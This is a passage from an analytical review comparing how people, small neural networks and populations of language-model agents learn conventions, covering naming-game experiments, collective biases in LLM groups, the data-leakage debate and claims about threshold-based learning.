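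The words were strings of 3 to 13 random letters. Each sentence had three words followed by the same three in a new order. Regular sentences swapped the first two (ABC BAC), and exceptions swapped the last two (ABC ACB). To test a network, the researchers gave it 1,000 pairs of sentences made of new words. One sentence in each pair followed the regular order, and the other followed an order that had never occurred in training (ABC CAB). The network got a pair right if it gave the regular sentence a higher overall probability. Guessing would score 50%.

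The researchers trained separate networks on different numbers of sentences with different shares of exceptions, using either four or ten passes through the data. With four passes, the networks learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even when there were no exceptions. With ten, they learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but something from 2,000. Under the Tolerance Principle, repeating the same sentences should make no difference. But ten passes through 4,000 sentences gave similar scores to four passes through 10,000, and both present 40,000 sentences in total.

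The networks did not follow the principle's threshold either. For 4,000 sentences the threshold is 482 exceptions, or 12%, and for 10,000 it is 1,085, or 11%. Networks should have learned the rule fully below the threshold and scored about 50% above it, but accuracy was often high even with many more exceptions. To look for a smaller jump, Friedman and colleagues fitted one straight line to the scores below the threshold and another to those above it, then tested the gap between the lines. They did this for six sets of results in which the networks had learned something, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. This test could miss a modest jump in noisy data, but it would be unlikely to miss the all-or-nothing change that the principle predicts.

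A weakness of this experiment is that the wrong answers used an order that never occurred in training. A network that assigned each familiar order a probability equal to its frequency in training would still choose the regular order over the new one every time, however many exceptions there were. The second experiment avoided this problem. Its "sentences" were strings of sixteen 0s and 1s. Regular strings began with 1, exceptions began with 0, and the other digits were random. In the test, the two strings in a pair differed only in their first digit, so the network had to choose between two patterns that had both occurred in training.

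With this simpler rule, the networks began to do better than chance at about 400 strings with four passes and 200 with ten. Accuracy again tended to fall gradually as exceptions became more common, with no significant drop at the threshold, which for 400 strings is 66 exceptions, or about 17%. A threshold follower would prefer the 1 every time up to that point and lose the preference beyond it, while a best replier would prefer it until exceptions reached half. The networks fit neither pattern. Averaging each score over three networks could have hidden a sharp drop if it came at a different point in each, but the first experiment used one network per score and found no sharp drop either.

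### Sixteen sentences or two thousand

The infants in Shi and Emond's study learned a similar word-order rule from 16 sentences. Friedman and colleagues conclude that BabyBERTa learns by a different mechanism. The gap in numbers is certainly large, but the learners also differed in how much experience they had besides the examples:

| Learner | Examples of the rule or convention | Other experience |
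|---|---|---|
| Infants, word order | 16 sentences, four times each | 14 months of life |
| BabyBERTa, word order | about 2,000 sentences, ten times each | none |
| BabyBERTa, first digit | about 200 strings, ten times each | none |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic agents | 20 actions | 800,000 simulated games |
| Cornelisse and colleagues' driving agents | 30 minutes of driving | about 63 simulated years |

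BabyBERTa had the harder task. It had to discover a relation between positions in a sentence that holds for any words, while the traffic agents only had to choose between two sides of the road. Still, the agents that needed only a little evidence about a convention had practised an enormous amount, and BabyBERTa had no other experience.

BabyBERTa could possibly learn from fewer than 2,000 sentences. The algorithm adjusts the network's connections after every 16 sentences. The networks had learned nothing after four passes through 4,000 sentences, which allow 1,000 adjustments, but had begun to learn after ten passes through 2,000, which allow 1,250. In the second experiment, learning began after 100 adjustments with four passes and 125 with ten. When learning begins seems to depend more on the total amount of training than on the number of different examples. Friedman and colleagues report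 only four and ten passes. With a hundred, the networks might have learned from far fewer sentences, or just memorized them.

BabyBERTa also had to discover that word order matters and that the second half of each sentence repeats the first. The random strings of letters it was given contained no clues from sound or meaning. The infants had been listening to speech for over a year, with brains that evolved to learn from it. Success was also measured differently, since the infants' average looking times don't show how reliably any one infant would have picked the right sentence out of a pair.

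A fairer experiment would train a network on a year's worth of ordinary speech, then give it the same 16 sentences and compare its surprisal for the two orders. Pretrained language models have already been trained on far more language than that before they are given a new task.

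## Language models playing the naming game, from 2024

A pretrained language model can play a naming game without any further training, because the rules and the player's experience both fit into its prompt. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built whole groups of players this way, in work they first released in 2024. (LLM stands for large language model.) Every agent in a group was the same model, but each had its own record of past encounters. Before each choice, the software sent the model a prompt containing:

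- the available names, which were single letters such as F and J;
- the payoffs, which were 100 points to each player for a match and a loss of 50 for a mismatch;
- the aim, which was to collect as many points as possible for oneself;
- both players' choices and the agent's payoff in each of its last five encounters.

The model replied with a letter and then a reason. The software compared the two agents' letters and added the result to both records.

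The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", but the software paired agents at random from the group. The agents had no information that a group existed. The software also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every encounter, so agents couldn't match just by picking the first one.

### How quickly the groups agreed

Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. With 24 agents choosing among ten letters, groups of every model settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by about round 15. If a round means as many encounters as there are agents, as it does in the same team's later papers, each agent had played about 30 times by then. People in mixed groups of 24 needed 20 to 22 encounters each, though they could type any name they liked.

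Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds. On average, the success rate rose much as it does in the minimal naming game, though this doesn't show that the models were following its rule.

### A preference that appears only in groups

When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their groups always settled on A. Single agents with no memory already preferred A, so this isn't surprising. Ashery and colleagues then looked for pairs of names between which a single agent was indifferent. In its first encounter, each of the four models chose Q and M about equally often. Their groups did not:

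| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Unlike the Llama results, Claude's 26 to 14 split could easily be luck, since 40 fair coin flips give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

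The choices of Llama 3.1 agents in their first three encounters show where the preference for M comes from. After one match, an agent almost always repeated the name. After one mismatch, it nearly always switched to the name its partner had used. Neither habit favours M. The preference appeared once an agent had failed twice and had seen each name once. If it had seen Q and then M, it said M 85% of the time. If it had seen M and then Q, it said Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the two orders, it chose M about 70% of the time. Each of these choices makes M a little more common in other agents' memories, and further interactions within the group amplify the preference.

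The researchers checked that the effect didn't depend on the prompt's wording or on the letters. It also appeared with random strings such as "XtmT2C", and in a version of Llama 3.1 that had completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

This makes the models' conventions less arbitrary than people's. Baronchelli's account of human conventions, in which chance selects one of several equivalent options, does not fit a group that ends up with M 40 times out of 40. In an extreme case, Ashery and colleagues started some groups of Llama 3.1 agents with only Q in every agent's memory, and these groups drifted to M without a committed minority. Each agent would have earned more by staying with Q while the others used it, so Q was still an equilibrium of the game, but the model's way of choosing could not keep the groups using Q.

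The tipping points in the table vary for the same reason. A group needs far fewer committed agents to switch to a name its members already lean towards than to switch away from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed the weakest preference, came closest to people. Human conventions survived minorities of up to 21% and fell to those of 25% or more. The comparison is loose, however, because Ashery and colleagues mostly counted a minority as successful only if it overturned the convention within 30 rounds, and the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five.

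### Larger groups

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for groups of thousands. But with two names and a memory window of five, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, because each encounter has four possible outcomes and the agent remembers between zero and five encounters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded the model's probability of choosing each name after every possible memory. They then simulated agents by looking up these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of groups in which the model itself made every choice.

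They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a model in the Qwen family, using eleven pairs of words that touch on stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had and sometimes created one, and it could also reverse one. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

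Chance mattered less as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can put either word in most agents' memories before the model's preference has had much effect. In a large group, lucky matches cancel out and the preference decides the outcome. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, separate groups of the same model will reach the same convention, which human groups are not known to do with equivalent names.

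### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 of these simulated agents on networks. For three of the four models, agreement was fastest when everyone could meet everyone and slowest when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The largest difference was for QwQ choosing between "she" and "he", which took twelve times as long with four fixed neighbours. Similarly, people with four fixed partners in the 2015 experiments failed to agree within 25 rounds. Unlike in those experiments, the network occasionally determined which word won. Large groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "she" when everyone could meet, and usually on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

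The tipping point depended on where the committed agents were. On the network where the number of connections varied most between agents, the median tipping point was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions. The tipping point also depended on the model, even when all agents could meet each other. The median minority needed to overturn a group's preferred word ranged from 17% for GPT-4o to 44% for QwQ, while the minority needed to overturn the other word ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.1 to 26% for Phi-4.

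Memory also matters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents choose a name from ten letters. Each agent had three neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten encounters. Four of the eight networks had evenly spread connections, so a name could travel quickly between any two agents, while the other four had clusters of agents with few links between them.

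In the evenly connected networks, agents with a memory of two matched 99.6% of the time by the end of a run, compared with 85.2% for agents with a memory of ten. Agents with longer memories still remembered encounters from before their neighbours had changed their choices. Shoham and Tennenholtz's much simpler agents also did better when they forgot. In the clustered networks, longer memory made groups stop changing sooner, after about 190 encounters instead of 926, but with several names still in use, because each cluster had settled on its own name, much like the neighbours on the human rings. The agents who linked clusters matched least often because they kept hearing different names from different clusters.

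### What rule the models follow

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two rules round by round, as researchers have done with people. They used each rule to predict an agent's choice from the exact contents of its memory. One was fictitious play limited to the memory window, which is another name for the best-reply rule. The other was reinforcement, which favours the letter that has earned the agent the most per attempt. They allowed for noise in both rules and fitted the amount separately to each run. They scored each rule by the probability it gave to the letter the agent chose.

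Best reply fitted better at all three memory lengths. The models' choices apparently depended on what their partners had chosen as well as on their own rewards, whereas the baboons may have relied on rewards alone. Other models behaved similarly. When the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini 240 memories from a stage when several letters were still competing, Claude chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94%.

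But best reply may have come out ahead only because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared it with just one other rule. They did not test sampling, imitation or the threshold rule. Llama 3.1's early choices suggest that it instead copied the latest name it had seen. After a match on Q followed by a partner who said M, it said M 94% of the time. Under best reply the two names tie in that case, because the agent has seen each once. The imitation rule from the 2026 study of people predicts Q, the latest name to have produced a match.

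Most of these experiments could not have detected the threshold rule, because two names can pass the threshold at once when the memory holds only five encounters. A memory of ten is more useful because a name then needs six appearances to pass, so only one name can pass at a time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's runs with that memory could show whether a model's choices change abruptly when a name goes from five appearances to six.

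De Nobili and colleagues studied a still smaller decision. They kept the minimal naming game's speakers and lists of names, but a language model decided whether the listener accepted a name. A yes counted as a success and a no as a failure, after which the listener added the name to its list as usual. Two rates describe such a listener: π, how often it accepts a name already on its list, and φ, how often it accepts one that isn't. In the original game π is 1 and φ is 0. With two names in a large group, they calculated that agreement grows when

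3π − 2φ > 1.

A listener that never accepts unfamiliar names therefore has to accept familiar ones more than a third of the time.

The experiments used groups of up to 150 agents with three small models and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Mistral 7B behaved almost like the original rule at every temperature. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted names it didn't have, especially at high temperatures, which slowed agreement. Phi-3 14B rarely did this, but it also rejected many names it already had. At the lowest temperature, its agents collected more than 30 names each and still hadn't agreed after 175,000 encounters, while at the highest they agreed after about 10,000.

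The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. It listed the agent's words and asked whether to add the new one, but the software added the word when the model answered no. A sensible listener could answer no because the word was already on the list. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change both rates. The experiment is better evidence of how a listener's errors affect a group than of how well these models recognise a familiar name.

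### Twelve models compared with people

Unlike these studies, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) set out to test whether models behave like people, using published results from human experiments as the standard. Twelve models played five kinds of game, including a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. Bin Tareaf counted a convention as established once at least 95% of the last 50 encounters were matches, and stopped a run after 3,000 encounters. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and anyone can download them.

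| Model | Runs that reached a convention | Smallest tested minority that overturned it in at least half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B | all | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | all | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B | all | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | 90% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | all | more than 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | more than 40% |
| R1-Distill-7B | all | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-7B | none | no convention to overturn |

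Ten of the twelve models formed conventions, as human groups do. But six of them did so in 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. Bin Tareaf had kept full records for five of the six, and in all five, each of the first twenty encounters was a match. In the first encounter, neither agent has anything to remember, and two players choosing at random from ten names match only one time in ten. These agents matched because they all chose the first name on the list, which was in the same order for every agent, and not because they had learned a convention from each other. The software also substituted the first name whenever it couldn't read a model's reply.

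Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models still agreed in every run, but took 75 to 129 encounters. Gemma-2-9B took 250 encounters, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs, and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill-7B, the only one of the twelve trained specifically to reason, took no longer with shuffled lists, though it settled on E instead of A.

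Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents do negotiate once they lack a shared list. The delay supports this, since some agents must have started with different names and then changed. But they had little to negotiate. A group counted as having agreed only when nearly all of its last 50 encounters were matches, so in the groups that took 75 to 129 encounters, agents had played only about two to seven times each before almost everyone was using the same name. The groups also settled on the same name as before the shuffle. For these models, a favourite name works like one of Schelling's focal points, and agents who start with a different name switch to it after a few encounters.

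Bin Tareaf reports that the models were between 2 and 28 times faster than the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 encounters. That baseline seems slow, because in Ashery and colleagues' simulations, also with 24 agents and ten names, the minimal naming game was about as fast as models that agreed by about round 15, or some 360 encounters. Compared with that baseline, Bin Tareaf's fastest models would be about five times as fast, not 28.

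#### The tipping points

Bin Tareaf could measure a tipping point for seven models, and none fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. But the measurements are too coarse to show that all seven differ from people. In a group of 24, five committed agents make 20.8% and six make 25%, so almost no result could fall inside the human range. Each figure is also the smallest minority that succeeded among those tested, so a figure of 30% means that the true tipping point lies between 30% and the next smaller share tested. The human tipping point is uncertain too, and could be anywhere between about 20% and 30%.

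The models that needed 20% or 30% committed agents could therefore be close to people. Those that needed 40% or more are harder to reconcile with the human results. Their higher thresholds may come from a bias toward particular names. If a group has already settled on the name its model favors, the committed agents have to overcome that bias as well as the other agents' memories. Ashery and colleagues tested each convention in both directions, and the share needed for Llama 3.1 was 42% in one direction and zero in the other. Bin Tareaf reports only one figure per model.

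#### Small changes in the prompt

Some details of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Agents also received a short description of who they were. When Bin Tareaf formatted this description as a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3-mini went from forming conventions in 90% of runs to forming none. When the prompt described the agent as self-interested, Llama-3.1-8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one. This model can evidently coordinate, so its failure in the standard game is weak evidence about its ability to learn.

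Across three of the games, rewording or rearranging the same information significantly changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the information itself did so in 56 of 111. Convention formation was the most robust result in the study. In the other games, the models often began as people do but later behaved differently. For example, people who repeatedly contribute to a shared pool tend to give less over time, but seven of eleven models gave more.

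### Learning the game or remembering it

The naming game is well known, and language models have probably been trained on papers about it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Ashery and colleagues' agents may therefore have been repeating what was in their training text. Data leakage means that a test contains material from a model's training. An agent trained on text about coordination games would have learned that players repeat a successful choice and that groups end up agreeing, so it would behave exactly like an agent that worked this out for itself.

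Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models, from small versions of Llama to GPT-4.1, recognised the game. They described it to each model and asked ten times whether it resembled anything in social science. They also asked for the best move after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge on one option. Barrie and Törnberg quote a GPT-4.1 response that predicted this but did not identify the game as the naming game.

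Recognising a game is weaker evidence than it seems. The payoffs are in the prompt, and anyone who reads that matches are rewarded and mismatches penalised can see that repeating a match makes sense. The question about how the game would "converge globally" also implied that it does converge, whereas the original prompt mentioned only two players. Barrie and Törnberg point out that people have a similar problem, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

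They also objected that the software itself deleted unsuccessful names after a match, making agreement almost inevitable. In Ashery and colleagues' paper, this deletion is part of the minimal naming game, which was simulated for comparison. The language models received a list of recent encounters that included mismatches, and the published choice probabilities include cases where the list shows a match on one name and then a partner using the other.

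Ashery and colleagues answered the main objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They argue that a model that recognises a game may still take the prompt literally and add nothing from its training. They also point to cooperation games in which models behave differently from the people in published experiments, and to the collective preferences, which differ between models. The last argument is the most convincing, because a model could learn from old papers that groups agree, but no paper would have taught it to prefer M to Q only after two failures. Leakage could explain why the groups reached a convention, but the preferences must have come from elsewhere in the models' training.

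#### What happened when the payoffs changed

One way to test whether a model uses what it knows about a game is to change the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour is no longer advantageous. Asking the model what it knows can't settle this. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in several games, and most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who refused got 40 points, so refusing any lower offer earned more than accepting it.

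Only R1-Distill-7B put its cut-off in the right place, refusing offers of 37 or less in over 95% of games and accepting 40 or more. Qwen3-32B started refusing offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were applying the human cut-off from memory. But Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40, which fits neither the payoffs nor the published experiments. Several models failed in ways that leakage can't explain. A model's ability to name a game also didn't predict how it behaved, which counts against using recognition as a test for leakage.

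Bin Tareaf altered the naming game to reward mismatches, but reports only that convention formation "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching", and treats this as a sign of robustness. If this means that agents kept matching when matching lost them points, it is evidence that they did not understand the new rules, since someone who did would try to avoid the partner's name. Agents that match regardless are following a habit, a favourite name or something they have read. An ordinary naming game would not distinguish them from agents that understand the rules.

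The strongest evidence that models learn during the game is that they respond differently to different memories. Gemini's choices followed what its partners had recently done even while several letters were in use, and it could not have learned from any published experiment which letter those partners would favour. Models may well get their general strategy from training, as people get theirs partly from experience of other games, but they have to learn the convention itself from the encounters unless they are already biased towards one letter.

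None of the models in these naming games came out after 2025, and many were small. Bin Tareaf cautions that the twelve-model results establish nothing about the most capable systems. The NormGym experiments included newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but those models had to discover a hidden norm that others already followed.

### When the players want different things

In ordinary naming games, every match earns the same payoff. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues studied games in which the players want to match but disagree about which match is best. They tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each game lasted ten rounds with the same partner, and the prompt listed the payoffs and all previous rounds.

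One was the game that economists call the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet:

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Model chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues therefore paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have scored 85. The result was the same when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the options or described the payoffs as dollars or coins.

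GPT-4's choices match the best-reply rule. A partner who alternates chooses football half the time, so football has an expected payoff of 5 and ballet 3.5. A player who only counts past choices would switch to ballet only if the partner had chosen it in more than 10 out of every 17 rounds. Counting ignores the order of the partner's choices, which is all that matters when someone is taking turns. The threshold rule, as researchers have applied it to the naming game, also ignores order.

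GPT-4 could predict what its partner would do next, but did not act on the prediction. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own, it coordinated better with the alternating program. They then had people play against GPT-4, and the pairs coordinated more successfully when GPT-4 predicted first than when it did not. People were also more likely to believe they were playing with another person when it predicted first.

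## Does the threshold show a limit of machine learning?

In *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions*, Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang warn that researchers who simulate human learning with language models are likely to overlook the simple, categorical process that the study found in people, because the models rely on "a brute force, statistically optimized approach". In a June 2026 interview on *If/Then*, a podcast from Stanford's business school, Guilbeault went further and argued that the threshold may point to a limit of current AI (McDowell, 2026).

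Guilbeault argued that people satisfice because their memory, attention and data are limited. In the games, he said, their early choices are "basically random", and then they leap to a stable understanding. A language model, by contrast, learns to fill in missing words from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He inferred that people must learn in a fundamentally different way, and that there may be a limit to how well language models can understand such leaps. He also said that he and his colleagues had repeated the experiments with language models, which behaved exactly as one would expect of optimizers. They planned to submit these results soon, but do not appear to have published them by early December.

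This question combines four claims, each of which could be true without the others. Machines might be unable to follow a threshold rule, or they might be able to follow one but not learn it from examples. Language models might choose conventions by optimizing, and machines might need far more data than people do.

### Following a threshold and learning one

A machine can follow the rule. The code that the researchers released, *name-game*, runs on a personal computer and simulates groups of agents that follow it. The better such a short program predicts people's leaps, the less reason there is to think that machines can't make them.

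Guilbeault mentions a debate about whether language models can leap, given that they have to move in a smooth, continuous way. Neural networks do compute continuous functions, but a continuous function can be very steep. The continuous curve 1/(1 + e^(−10(*n* − 7.5))) rises from under 1% when *n* is 7 to over 99% when *n* is 8. The number of Marys in a player's memory is always a whole number, so nobody could tell this curve from a sharp threshold.

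It is less certain whether a network would learn such a threshold from examples. Friedman and colleagues found no sign of Yang's threshold in BabyBERTa. But networks often improve suddenly during training. In the best-known case, grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then abruptly starts to get the new ones right, sometimes thousands of training steps later. According to *ILDR* (2026), researchers first saw this in small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists other sudden changes, including one in which language models begin to track the grammatical structure of sentences.

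Grokking resembles what happened to Adam, who got every irregular verb right until he suddenly said "feeled". However, a grokking network changes while it trains repeatedly on the same examples, and under the Tolerance Principle repetition should make no difference. Grokking shows that networks can switch abruptly from memorizing to generalizing, but not that they switch at Yang's threshold or for the reasons he gives.

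A sudden improvement can also hide gradual learning. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a very small network to read a list of 16 numbers and add each one to the number before it, in modular arithmetic. The network made little progress for a while, then quickly learned to do it perfectly. But during the plateau it was already giving more and more weight to the right pairs of numbers. When Gopalani and Hu increased that weight themselves, the sudden improvement came sooner. People's leaps may have a similar explanation. A noisy best replier also seems to commit suddenly, although only the names in its memory have changed.

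Language models can also change their behavior abruptly within a single prompt, without further training. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested how models from the GPT-3.5 generation continue sequences of two symbols. Depending on features of the sequence such as its length, the output switched sharply from seemingly random symbols to exact repetition. The task involved no coordination with others, but the output showed the kind of switch from apparent randomness to a fixed pattern that Guilbeault doubts models can capture.

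Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that a Bayesian model predicts such changes well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how a character with particular views would answer yes-or-no questions. As the examples accumulated, Llama's answers shifted towards the character's, slowly at first and then quickly, before levelling off.

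A simplified case shows why a Bayesian learner's behaviour can leap. Suppose the odds in favour of an idea start at 1 to 1,000, and every example doubles them. The learner gives the idea a probability of 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Each example was equally strong evidence, but nearly all the change came between the fifth and the fifteenth. A leap in someone's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that they aren't optimizing.

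### Varying before committing

Guilbeault's argument has more support about what happens before the leap. A threshold follower samples until one name passes the threshold, and language models are bad at choosing options in given proportions. In one experiment in *Failure to Mix* (2025), models had to answer 0, 1 or 2 with set probabilities. When 1 was supposed to be the most likely answer, at 40%, they gave it nearly every time.

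*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports a similar failure in six newer models that could see their own earlier choices. When told to choose two actions in unequal proportions, the most advanced models chose almost only one. When told to choose them in equal proportions, five of the six models came close to 50%, but they did so by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, compared with half for a fair coin.

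This is a real difference from the sampling that Guilbeault and colleagues attribute to people, but it may not be a deep one. When given an external source of randomness, the most advanced models in *Do Language Models Mix?* chose the less likely action 168 to 179 times in 960, close to the 166 that the instructions implied. Following an instruction to mix is also different from being undecided. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 had no instruction to vary its answers, yet in some cases it chose one of two names only 45% of the time.

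### What language models optimize

Guilbeault conflates how language models are trained with how they play by calling them optimizers. Training optimizes a network's predictions, which doesn't mean the network will optimize its payoff in a game. Suppose researchers train a network to predict the choices of threshold followers. After seven Marys and five Annas, its average error is lowest if it gives Mary a probability of 58%. After eight Marys and four Annas, the best prediction gives Mary a probability of 100%. A perfectly optimized network would therefore reproduce the threshold, and if it chose names with these probabilities, it would play like a satisficer.

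Language models differ in how they play. In a gambling task described in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two of the five models kept closely to the bets with the highest expected value, while the choices of people and the other three models varied more. In networks of Gemini agents playing the naming game, best reply also fitted the agents' choices better than reinforcement, the only other rule compared.

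In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), language models made repeated choices over 100 rounds, and 78% to 91% of their choices matched those of a player who goes by the latest outcome. People showed this bias much less. In most of the tasks, neither the models nor the people improved much with practice. An optimizer with a good record of past outcomes would not ignore most of it, so the models were further from optimizing than people were on these tasks.

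Several of the language models Bin Tareaf tested agreed on a name without learning from their partners, because they favoured the same name from the start. The agents had no evidence yet, so they were neither optimizing on evidence nor satisficing. Choosing its favoured name would be optimal for an agent that knew its partner was a copy of itself, but the prompt did not include this information.

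People sometimes look more like optimizers than Guilbeault's account suggests. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) describes a card game in which partners coordinate by when they play their cards. A Bayesian strategy fitted both people's and language models' expectations of their partners better than simpler alternatives did. Some models played faster and more successfully than the most efficient human groups.

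The unpublished experiments could still show that language models play the naming game differently from people, but only if they cover several models, shuffle any list of names, and let agents remember at least seven encounters. For many models, researchers could test this without running the game. They could show a model a memory in which seven of the twelve names are Mary, then one in which eight are, and compare the probabilities it gives to "Mary". Best reply predicts no change, while the threshold rule predicts a jump.

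### Networks trained on people's choices

Guilbeault also suggests that a model which learns about people by prediction may never understand them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained this way, Centaur. It is a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

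Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks, Centaur often still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, apparently by using patterns in their earlier choices. A model could predict most choices in the naming game the same way, because once a group has agreed, people usually type what they typed last time.

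These criticisms are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind. They support Guilbeault less strongly, because his argument requires some human behaviour that such a network can't learn to predict. The obvious test would be to train such a network on naming-game records and see whether its predictions jump at the eighth slot, assuming people's choices do.

### Who needs more data

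People learn language from less data than language models do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words, while a child hears about 100 million words by the early teens. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) also describes babies as much faster and more efficient language learners than large language models.

The comparison is very different for a new convention, where most of the models that Ashery and colleagues tested needed only slightly more encounters than people to agree on a name. Both the models and the people had learned a great deal beforehand. The people were adults with decades of experience of names, games and other people, and evolution had shaped their brains. Guilbeault concedes that biology may have helped people. He objects that language models also have a "crutch" in training, because sentences are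 almost perfectly designed to be learned from. But children learn from sentences too, and in a naming game a model gets the same noisy evidence as a person.

The answer depends on whether pretraining counts. If it does, people need far less data than machines do, but this was known long before 2026 and the threshold adds nothing to it. The naming and mind-reading games measured how adults use a dozen or so new observations, so they can't show how much experience those adults needed before they could do that.

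### Leaps in mathematics

Guilbeault connects the threshold to the larger leaps that some mathematicians make. He says they sense that a problem can be solved in a certain way and hold on to that intuition through ten years of failure, until they succeed. He also cites a study that found mathematicians at a blackboard move more erratically just before an insight. He doubts that current approaches to AI can turn such disorder into understanding.

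This doubt is hard to reconcile with the AI proofs of 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The stories of ten-year hunches are also weak evidence for the power of intuition because, as Guilbeault himself says, we don't hear about the hunches that fail.

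We can't tell from a finished proof whether its author had anything like an intuition. Either the AI systems make leaps of some kind, or hard mathematics needs fewer leaps than Guilbeault thinks. In both cases, his argument gives no reason to expect a limit on what machines can prove. The argument is also only loosely connected to the naming game, since noticing that eight of the last twelve people said "Mary" has little in common with solving a problem after ten years.

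### AI agents among people

The differences between people and machines matter more when the two have to agree. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds, taking turns as describer and chooser. Some pairs were two people, some two copies of GPT-5, and some one of each.

| | Correct choices, first ten rounds | Correct choices, last ten rounds |
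|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

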